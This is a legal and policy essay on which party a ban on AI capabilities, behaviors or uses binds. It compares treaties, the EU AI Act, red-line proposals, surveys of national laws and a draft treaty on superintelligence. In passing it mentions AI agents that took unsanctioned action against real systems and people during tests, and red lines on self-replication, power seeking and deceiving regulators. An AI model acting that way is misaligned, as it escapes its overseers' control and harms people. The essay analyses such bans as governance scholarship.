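# Who bears the duty when an AI capability, behavior or use is banned

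## The three kinds of ban and the parties they could bind

An AI prohibition is a rule that forbids people from building certain AI systems, letting them act in certain ways, or using them for certain purposes. Some prohibitions are already law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring. Others are proposals, the most ambitious of which are for "red lines", prohibitions meant to hold in all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and the nonprofit The Future Society, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.

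Every prohibition needs a duty-bearer, the party that must obey it. An AI system cannot be one, since it has no money or liberty for a court to take away. A rule like "AI must never help anyone build a biological weapon" therefore leaves open who must comply. It might bind the company that trained the model, the company that put it online, the user, or a government. Which of them it binds depends first on what exactly the rule forbids.

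### One danger, three bans

Take that same danger, help with making a biological weapon, and write the rule three ways.

A capability ban prohibits making or holding an AI system that can do a specified thing, whether or not it ever does it. For example, a ban could forbid anyone to make or hold a model that can guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen. A laboratory would break this rule as soon as its training run produced such a model, even if the model was kept on a locked server and never answered a question about biology.

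A behavior ban prohibits an AI system from acting in a specified way, whether or not anyone told it to. For example, a ban might forbid a model to give certain guidance. A model that is able to give the guidance complies if it refuses every time, but it breaks the rule if it gives the guidance even once, whether in response to a cleverly worded request or unasked during another task.

A use ban prohibits people or institutions from applying an AI system to a specified purpose, in this case developing a biological weapon. A person who seeks the system's help to develop one breaks the ban, but a vaccine researcher who reads the same text for a lawful purpose does not.

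The same event can break some of these bans and not others. Suppose a would-be attacker asks a highly capable model for a dangerous protocol and the model refuses. The laboratory that built the model has broken the capability ban, nobody has broken the behavior ban, and the attacker has broken the use ban only if it covers attempts. If a model gives a dangerous protocol to a student who asked about yeast, the capability and behavior bans are both broken, but the student has done nothing wrong. If an attacker uses an ordinary model to translate order forms for laboratory equipment, only the use ban is broken, because the model has no dangerous ability and gives no dangerous answer.

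The behavior ban is probably the hardest of the three to define for this danger. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article by members of its council on the future of AI, includes "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" among its possible red lines but concedes that this line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a schoolchild may give a trained microbiologist a missing step. Whoever bears the duty under a behavior ban therefore has to guess what the user intends and already knows.

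*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing rules differently, into capability, use and outcome prohibitions. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result regardless of design or intent, which makes it similar to a behavior ban but not identical. If a model prints the protocol and nobody falls ill, it has broken a behavior ban but not an outcome prohibition on mass poisoning. The paper also pairs each kind of prohibition with a method of enforcement: testing before release for capabilities, policing of conduct for uses, and incident reports and liability for outcomes.

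### The parties, and why one body can be several of them

The developer is the party that trains or substantially modifies a model. EU law has a near equivalent, the "provider", but that term depends on who puts the model or system on the market or into service. The deployer runs a system under its own authority, and may be a company, an agency or a testing body. The user gives the running system its instructions. The host state is the state in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the developer works. Few host states matter for the strongest models because, as Schwab and colleagues note, developers build most of those models in the United States and China. A state can also be a user, when an army or a ministry gives the instructions.

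These are all roles, and a single body can hold several. A company that trains a model, runs a public chatbot on it and has its own engineers use the chatbot is developer, deployer and user at once. A hospital that retrains a freely downloadable model heavily enough may turn from a deployer into a developer without realizing it. A state can also be a deployer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. A testing institute that runs somebody else's model is its deployer, and this one is also part of a state. A developer that tests its own model is also a deployer.

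A clause addressed to one role binds a company only while it acts in that role. A duty on "deployers" covers the company's chatbot but not what the company did in training. The word "holding" in a capability ban covers more parties. It applies first to the developer, but also to a deployer that keeps its own copy of the model and to a thief who steals one.

### Complying, paying and answering to other states

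People who ask who is "responsible" for a breach may mean who had to comply with the rule, who pays or goes to prison afterwards, or which state has to answer to other states, and the answers often differ.

Suppose a developer in one country trains a model, a software firm in a second country builds a laboratory assistant on top of it, and a customer in a third country uses the assistant to grow a pathogen that infects the neighbors. A behavior ban might require the developer to keep the model from giving such help. A court could still order the software firm to compensate the victims if the law governing the firm imposes strict liability, meaning liability for harm without proof of fault. The third country's government may also have a complaint against the developer's host state for letting the developer work without any supervision. A rule that says only that "developers are responsible"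 would give a judge little guidance on any of these obligations.

International law already keeps these questions apart in at least one field, deep-sea mining. A company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained what the sponsor owes in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The mining company has to follow the rules. If it breaks them, the sponsoring state does not become liable automatically. The state is liable only for its own failure to "ensure" compliance, which the chamber read as a duty to make its best efforts and not as a guarantee of the result. A state that has passed suitable laws and taken reasonable administrative measures owes nothing for damage that the company's breach causes. ITLOS called this an obligation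 of due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. (Sometimes the law goes further and treats an act as the state's own, a step that lawyers call attribution.)

The seabed regime shows that negotiators can answer each question separately. It is unusually tidy, though, because states wrote its provisions into a treaty for an industry that could not start work without a sponsor, whereas AI developers need no sponsor.

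### Why a treaty does not normally bind a company

Most red-line proposals aim at an international agreement, but treaties do not usually impose duties directly on AI companies. A treaty is an agreement between states, and its rules, as ITLOS put it, are "binding only on the subjects of international law that have accepted them". A company has not accepted those rules and generally cannot join the treaty.

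A treaty cannot, as such, create direct rights and obligations for private individuals, but the parties to it may intend it to include rules that do. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, recognized both points in its 1928 opinion in the *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig Case (the Beamtenabkommen)*. After the First World War, railway employees in the Free City of Danzig had passed into the service of the Polish railways under an agreement between Danzig and Poland. When some of them sued for money they believed the railway owed them, Poland replied that the agreement created rights only between the two governments. The Court ruled against Poland because it found that the two governments had intended the agreement to create rights and obligations for individuals. States could therefore in principle write an AI treaty that addresses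 companies directly, provided that they intend to do so and the text shows it. A few existing treaties already settle which private operator must pay for an accident.

Human rights law gives companies no direct duties either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) examines the right to life and concludes that international human rights law does not currently oblige private AI developers to guard against catastrophe. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are soft law and not legally binding. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* places the duty on governments instead, arguing that a state must regulate the developers under its control even where the evidence of danger is uncertain. The claim about uncertain evidence rests on the precautionary principle, whose exact legal content lawyers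 still dispute, so it is much less secure than the finding that companies have no direct duty.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes states as the main bearers of formal obligations but notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, places obligations on individuals. The court tries people only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and it has no power over companies. If an officer used a model to plan a biological attack on a town, the court might try the officer. It could also try an executive of the company that trained the model if the executive knowingly took part, but it could not try the company. Building or holding a dangerous model is not in itself a crime under the Statute.

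A treaty ban binds everyone else only through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest model. It obliges each member state to prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing what the convention forbids to states. Opinio Juris' *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013) explains that the convention is not self-executing in the United States, so courts cannot apply it to anyone until Congress passes a statute. Congress did so, and prosecutors later used the statute against a private citizen, Carol Anne Bond, in what amounted to a local poisoning case. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that Congress had not intended the statute to reach conduct like Bond's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court also found that the convention had not required so sweeping a law. Bond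 was therefore bound only by the statute as the Court interpreted it, however broad the convention was.

The one binding international treaty on AI leaves even more to each state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, as a set of principles that states put into effect through their own law. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. Each party may apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures" toward them. Norway chose to apply them and Ukraine chose other measures, according to *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank. An AI company with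 offices in both countries could therefore face different duties under the treaty. The European Union, which ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), attached its own declaration on private actors.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* foresees the same route. A treaty would come first, and national governments would then write it into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and impose penalties. Until a government writes the treaty into domestic law, a company inside its borders can cross the treaty's red line without breaking any law that applies to the company.

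### The campaign's two boxes, and the ban they hide

The campaign's literature mostly sorts red lines into two kinds, uses and behaviors. In the World Economic Forum article, use bans restrain people and, like most rules about human conduct, work mainly through penalties after the fact. Behavior bans cover what a system must not do, such as spying through webcams, even to fulfill a legitimate request. They may also call for design requirements before release.

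*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* assigns parties to the two kinds of ban more firmly. It is a civil society article on the OECD's AI policy site and does not speak for the OECD. In its account, use bans limit deployers and users, while behavior bans apply to the design of the system. The system must refuse help with biological weapons however the user phrases the request, and the obligation to prove that it will refuse lies "squarely on the developer". The World Economic Forum article sorts bans the same way but holds developers, deployers and end users all responsible for compliance, so the two articles disagree about who is responsible for a system's behavior.

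Neither has a separate place for capability bans, which are often listed as bans on behavior instead. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* explains behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. Its list of behavioral red lines includes a ban on developing systems that nobody could shut down immediately if they escaped human control. It also quotes OpenAI's policy of halting development above a critical level of cyber-offense capability as a sign that companies already observe behavioral red lines, but a model can cross that threshold without attacking anything. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report by one of the campaign's own organizers, lists applications, capabilities and behaviors separately, which suggests that the shorter division is more a convenience than a considered position. The shorter division may do little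 harm in describing current law, where Schwab and colleagues found far more bans on uses than on capabilities.

The difference matters a great deal to a developer. The World Economic Forum article says that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes prohibiting the development of systems "capable of" replicating without human authorization. A company whose model could copy itself but never has would comply with the first wording and breach the second.

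## Reading a ban's wording to find whom it binds

Neither of those two wordings names the company that would have to obey it, and many proposed red lines have the same gap. A reader can usually fill it by checking five things in the clause: its grammatical subject, the verb it forbids, when a breach occurs, who could prevent it at that moment, and the party the text names for enforcement. A court would also look at the definitions, the rest of the document and its own rules of interpretation, any of which may override this reading.

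### Five things to look for in a clause

The grammatical subject is the first thing to check because it sometimes names the duty-bearer. A clause that begins "Providers shall" binds providers, but if it begins "AI systems shall", the reader has to find the duty-bearer elsewhere. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, distinguishes general obligations from "agentive" ones, which apply only to a particular kind of party. Article 8 of the Act states a general obligation, that "High-risk AI systems shall comply" with a set of requirements, but this wording doesn't identify who must make them comply. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its system falls short to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and Article 23 requires an importer to verify that a system conforms before putting it on the market.

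A ban's verb often shows which role it binds when its grammatical subject does not. "Develop", "train", "hold", "deploy", "release" and "direct" each fit one role better than the others. One red line in The Future Society's report is that AI systems "must not be used to" monitor people for their political beliefs. The subject is the system, but the duty falls on whoever uses it. A clause is a behavior ban if its verb describes something the system does, such as copying itself or deceiving someone. A clause with "be able to" is usually a capability ban.

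The auxiliary verb also affects what a rule requires. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, the EU and Brazil mostly write "shall not", while Japan and Taiwan mostly write "must" and prescribe steps to prevent a harm. An organization that takes those steps has complied even if the harm follows. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates rely on "should", which does not create a real obligation.

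The verb in a ban determines when it is breached. A developer breaks a ban on developing a model during training, perhaps months before anyone outside the company hears of the model. A company breaks a ban on release on the day of release, and a user breaks a ban on use by using the system for the forbidden purpose. Some duties begin with a belief. Lawniczak points out that Article 20 applies once the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply, whether or not that is true.

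Who could have prevented the breach at that moment? During training it is the developer, and perhaps a government with inspectors on site. Once anyone can download the model, the developer has little control left, and the deployer or user has most of it. The answer is evidence of whom the drafter had in mind, but it does not prove who bears the duty. Several parties may have been able to step in, and a law can hold a company liable for something it could not have stopped. (Whether the party best placed to prevent a harm *should* answer for it is a separate argument, and behavior bans raise it most sharply.)

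The enforcer named in a ban helps check the other answers about whom the ban binds. Licensing authorities deal with companies, the police mostly with individuals, and an international inspectorate with states. Schwab and colleagues found a prohibition in Singapore that names a returning officer, the official who runs an election, as its monitor. That rule almost certainly covers what people publish during a campaign, since a returning officer is very unlikely to be able to inspect a training run.

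Enforcers can have duties too. Under Article 36 of the AI Act, if an organization that assesses AI systems stops meeting the requirements for that work, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Lawniczak uses this as an example of one party's breach creating another party's duty.

### The Beijing statement and its successors

In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, and the grammatical subject of each is an AI system.

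Under three of the lines, no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. These are capability bans, and the developer is the obvious party to comply with them, during training. The line on power seeking is a behavior ban, because under it no system "should take actions" to increase its power unduly. A model that could take over a company's servers complies with this ban as long as it doesn't do so.

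It is harder to tell whom the line on weapons binds. It says that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, so a breach requires someone whose ability has increased. A model on a locked server has not increased anyone's ability, and neither has a model that tells an expert only what the expert already knew. The line also says that no system should violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Only states are parties to those conventions, so this addition has no effect if read literally, and a drafter would have to specify whose violation counts.

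A roadmap after the five red lines partly fills the gap. Under it, domestic regulators should adopt requirements that prevent crossings, and developers should have to demonstrate, for example by rigorous testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. This burden of proof differs from a duty not to cross the lines, because a developer with a harmless model and poor evidence would fail the first without breaching the second. The statement also does not specify whether a developer without the proof must stop training, delay release or keep testing. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, classifies the statement as applying primarily to government, which is a fair reading of the roadmap but an odd reading of the red lines.

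Six months later, after a meeting in Venice, the same series issued a statement that made the developer the grammatical subject. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that none of their systems will cross lines like the ones drawn in Beijing. That sentence identifies who bears the duty, what they must do and who enforces it, but leaves unclear when a developer would be in breach. Elsewhere the statement asks for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before a company deploys a model above certain capability thresholds, but the quoted sentence also covers systems still in development.

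The Venice statement also has clauses for governments, such as "States should mandate that developers conduct regular testing for concerning capabilities." This clause gives states a duty to legislate, and a state falls short by failing to pass the law. A developer that never tests its models has not breached the clause, though it would break the national law once there was one. The clause has no deadline, so it is hard to say when a state has failed, and a treaty version would need a date. The statement proposes an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, with market access as one possible lever. It also suggests that states could give individual engineers a duty to protect the public interest, like the duty doctors and lawyers have. Because one document can contain duties for governments, companies and employees, a reader has to check whom each clause binds.

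The declaration from the fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, again addressed states. It calls on them to commit to coordinated efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The Global Call's examples

Most of the example red lines on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website begin with "Prohibiting" and do not name whom they bind, so the reader has to infer this from the banned act. The first would prohibit "the delegation of nuclear launch authority" to AI systems. Only a nuclear-armed state has that authority to delegate, so the duty clearly falls on such states.

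The campaign also lists four red lines on behaviors. They forbid the development of self-replicating systems, the development of unstoppable systems, the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents, and the deployment of systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction. All four verbs point to developers and deployers, although the heading suggests acts of the machine. The ban on "uncontrolled release" lets a laboratory build a cyberoffensive agent and keep it, and it is unclear whether a laboratory has "released" an agent that a thief steals.

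Two of the examples on uses are less clear-cut. One would prohibit the deployment of systems with persuasive abilities above those of human experts "and that are used to manipulate" large populations. A deployer could release such a system lawfully and later breach the ban because of what a customer did with it. Another would prohibit "the use of AI systems from generating" child sexual abuse material. This wording mixes a ban on people using systems to generate the material, which binds users, with a ban on systems generating it, which leaves the developer or deployer to make sure that they refuse. The wording is probably a mistake, but a court applying it would have to choose between the two readings.

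The campaign endorses none of these specific lines, and it would be unfair to judge them as finished law. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organizers, has called the exact wording "pretty finicky" and argued that a dedicated negotiation must settle it.

### Moving the duty by rewriting one sentence

Negotiators can move a duty from one party to another by changing very few words. The table starts from a shortened version of the Beijing line on self-replication.

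| Wording | Who must comply | When a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. | The text names nobody; the developer is the likeliest candidate | When a system gains the ability |
| No developer shall train a system that can copy itself without human approval. | The developer | When training produces the ability |
| No deployer shall give a system the access it needs to copy itself without human approval. | The deployer | When the deployer grants the access |
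| No person shall instruct a system to copy itself without the deployer's approval. | The user | When the user gives the instruction |
| Each state shall prohibit anyone in its territory from training a system that can copy itself without human approval. | The state | When the deadline for legislation passes |

The rewriting also changes what remains lawful. The deployer's version lets a laboratory train the system as long as nobody gives it the access. The user's version does not cover a system that copies itself unprompted, which is surely the case that worried the scientists in Beijing. Under the last version, a company has no duty until its government legislates.

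Sometimes the harm a ban covers changes along with who bears the duty. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses impersonation as an example of both a use ban and a behavior ban. The use ban forbids anyone from directing a system to impersonate someone, while the behavior ban forbids the system from ever passing itself off as human. A customer-service bot that claims to be a made-up employee breaks the behavior ban but probably not the use ban. The article's behavior ban on surveillance also requires systems to be "unable" to conduct it, while the one on biological weapons requires them only to refuse. Inability is a much stricter standard, so a developer would need to know which one applied.

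### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues shows which forms lawmakers and regulators have chosen. Five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, up to 30 July 2026. They worked from the original texts and classified each relevant section under a fixed set of definitions. AI models helped with about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each of those against its source. The team found 101 documents relevant to general-purpose AI, which contained 127 prohibitions.

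Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans, including those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a developer could not tell from the text what level of capability is banned.

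These texts often do not name a party responsible for enforcement, the fifth item in the procedure. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions do not specify how a breach would be detected. Most of the others either rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or leave the monitor unspecified, and the study's percentages imply that only about eight of the 127 name an outside monitor. Absolute bans specify a means of detection less often than conditional ones, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to absolute bans typically appearing in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or reputational pressure.

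The study also shows that governments address loss of human control over AI in different ways. Ethics documents in the Emirates state that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans, but they don't identify who has the duty to prevent this. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers kill switches and limits on self-replication, and is mandatory for the state's own agencies, which are mostly deployers. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, which would also most naturally be the deployer's responsibility. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains an obligation not to proceed, which binds the company that signs the code.

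The study's main limits are that it leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models, and rules on defense and national security. Both exclusions probably affect the ratio of 90 to 24. A country with no frontier developer has no frontier training run to forbid, so it has more reason to write rules for deployers and users. Any bans on autonomous weapons would be in the excluded material. The researchers did not pick the twenty at random and warn against generalizing from them. They counted sections of text, so a long law weighs more than a short one, and they did not observe whether anyone obeys.

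Schwab and colleagues considered sorting prohibitions into uses and behaviors, as the red-lines campaign does, but almost all of them would have fallen into one category. They say this is because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons, meaning the people and organizations that the law can hold to a duty. Prohibitions also cluster in areas such as children's safety and manipulation, where older law already forbids the conduct, identifies who must comply and provides for enforcement. A legislature can extend such a law to AI with an amendment, but it has no equivalent starting point for a rule about what a model can do.

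The 13 outcome prohibitions are not a count of behavior bans, because a forbidden act may harm nobody and harm can occur even when a model does nothing forbidden. For example, if a model follows wrong instructions from a water plant's operators, the water may be contaminated. The number of behavior bans in the twenty jurisdictions is unknown, because a rule that chatbots must refuse certain requests could have gone under any of the study's three headings, depending on its wording.

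### Common misreadings

A treaty usually binds the states that accept it, even if its wording mentions only AI systems. A statement by scientists binds nobody, at least in law, until a government adopts it. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes growing support for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. The states that accepted this ban would have to obey it, although the rule would be about weapons. SIPRI also cites the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

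The opposite mistake is to conclude that a rule about systems binds everyone involved with one. The World Economic Forum article invites this reading by giving developers, deployers and end users shared responsibility. If that shared responsibility were law, the student who asked an innocent question about yeast could be in breach along with the company whose model answered with a dangerous protocol. Each party could also blame the other two.

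A ban that uses the word "able" may also be about authority rather than capability. At a meeting of experts in December 2025, The Future Society recorded a proposed line that no AI "should be able to define or decide criminal sanctions". Any chatbot can suggest a prison sentence, so the line is about authority, and the duty-bearer is the court or legislature that might hand that authority over. Another line from the meeting would prohibit any system with the capability to trigger a nuclear launch autonomously. A model gains that capability when a military connects it to the launch system, so the state with the weapons is a better candidate for the duty than the company that trained the model.

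The party that a text addresses may not be the party whose conduct it aims to restrict. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* calls on governments to reach an agreement that would make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds. The red lines are therefore meant to limit companies rather than the governments addressed, but companies do not yet have a duty under them.

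## Capability bans: developers and the states that host them

A capability ban falls first on the developer because the ban is breached as soon as the system exists, and the system may not yet have a deployer or user. Some of the strongest models may never leave the company that trains them, so a rule that takes effect on release would not cover them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use.

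*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a bill that the two members of the US Congress announced in September 2026. The bill would forbid any "person or entity" from developing or deploying a superintelligent system, so it would apply to engineers as well as their companies. The definition covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because it includes systems that can easily be modified, a developer would be responsible for what its model could become with a little more work by somebody else. "A broad range" is loose enough that a prosecutor might argue some models already on sale qualify.

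The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors announced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring mentions superintelligence bans among ideas with some bipartisan support, but expects divided government to limit what becomes law.

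### What the developer has to do

Before training starts, the developer has to forecast what the planned run will produce, and such forecasts are unreliable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit training by capability but concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A careful developer therefore has to leave a safety margin, for example by planning a smaller run or excluding pathogen data from training.

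The developer then has to test during training, because a test at the end may come weeks after the breach. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals and can test each one. If the results show the model getting close to the forbidden ability, the developer has to stop. Several companies have promised something like this. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta's promise to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development" and Anthropic's to pause scaling or delay deployment if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. It complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise, which is the main reason to put it in a statute.

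If the ability appears anyway, the developer has to remove it or destroy the model. Training the model to refuse does not count as removal. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new federal agency would supervise the removal or destruction. Until that work is finished, the developer has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, from theft.

If a ban covers "holding" a model with the banned ability, a developer is in breach as soon as it discovers the ability, even if it reports the discovery at once and locks the model away. This gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Drafters can avoid this by allowing a developer that reports promptly to hold the model securely for a short period, until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

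### What the host state has to do

A host state must first pass the law, and then needs a way to stop a training run before it breaches the ban, usually by requiring a license. The American proposals mostly intervene later. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new agency has written its rules, but its approval step comes before deployment rather than before training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft in which Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. A power to block releases would not stop a company from developing a model it never meant to release.

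In the United States, inspection depends on AI companies' consent. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show models to the government before deploying them. A federal testing center also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A capability ban would need inspectors who can demand entry during training.

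Sanders and Casar propose punishing individuals with up to 20 years in prison and entities with a "corporate death penalty." A separate body of law, on due diligence, governs how hard a state must try to catch offenders.

The state also has to refrain from building the banned system itself. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so a drafter who wants to bind a defense laboratory should name it. The state could also get around the ban by buying the system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the US government has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. It also cites research finding that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating a private company's abilities as an extension of American state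 power. A ban that restrained companies but exempted the state's own projects would therefore probably not reassure a rival.

### Laws that count computing power

Existing laws on frontier developers avoid the forecasting problem by counting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training starts.

The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for the computation used to train a model. CSIS puts the lower one at 10^23 operations, above which the provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. The European AI Office can apply these additional duties to a smaller model that poses a similar risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and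 adds a revenue test of $500 million a year. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more above 10^25.

None of these laws forbids a developer to train or keep a model because of what it can do. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If a company's assessment shows that its model could help a novice obtain a pathogen, the company has to write that down and take steps to reduce the risk, but it doesn't have to delete the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills.

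The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal bill, takes the same approach. Its full title lists oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, and it covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The July version would have barred states from adding certain duties, but one of the bill's sponsors released an outline in November under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that outline, a developer could owe duties to both the federal government and California for the same training run.

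Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability level fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing California's threshold. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered.

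### Draft treaties that would ban the training

The most detailed draft ban is the agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. It would make training above 10^24 operations illegal and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's upper threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 operations, while the EU places that model only in its lower tier unless the AI Office designates it.

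Every duty in its main articles falls on a state. Companies appear only as entities "within its jurisdiction".

| Article | What each member state must do or avoid itself | What it must make others do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to | Prohibit and prevent its development within its borders and jurisdiction |
| IV | Not train above the limit, and report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts | Permit no entity in its jurisdiction to train above the limit |
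| V | Register every large cluster of AI chips | Ensure that owners keep those clusters in declared, monitored facilities |
| VIII | Not conduct or assist prohibited research | Prohibit and prevent such research by any entity in its jurisdiction |

Article VI prohibits members from selling or transferring AI chips without authorization. It also provides that chip production "will be halted" at plants that nobody can monitor, but it does not identify who must halt it. Negotiators should specify who is responsible, because the plant's owner and its government could each wait for the other to act.

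Several versions of the draft are in circulation. The 2025 text states that each party "does not develop" superintelligence, which reads more like a description than a command. *Article I* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, has the firmer "shall not develop". According to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), members need not enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the proposal in July under its original title and admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

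An earlier, shorter proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and leave enforcement to an agency that states would negotiate later. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay for the magazine Persuasion, again places the duty on states, which would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on their territory.

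### When the model or the developer moves

A capability ban is easiest to apply when one company trains one model in one country and keeps it there. In other cases, several parties share the duty, and it can pass from one party to another within weeks.

Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in June an outside researcher finds that it has a banned ability. On a literal reading, the developer broke the ban during training, when nobody knew about the ability, and every deployer with its own copy has held a banned model since March. From June the developer has to withdraw the model and warn the deployers and the authorities. Once warned, each deployer has to stop using its copy and delete it, and the host state has to check that it has done so. It would be fairer to punish each party only for what it did after it knew or should have known, which is roughly how Article 20 of the AI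 Act treats providers of high-risk systems. The MIRI draft gives little guidance on this case. A member that discovers an illegal training run must report and halt it, but a finished run can't be halted. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of a dangerous model would need more invasive measures than controlling its training.

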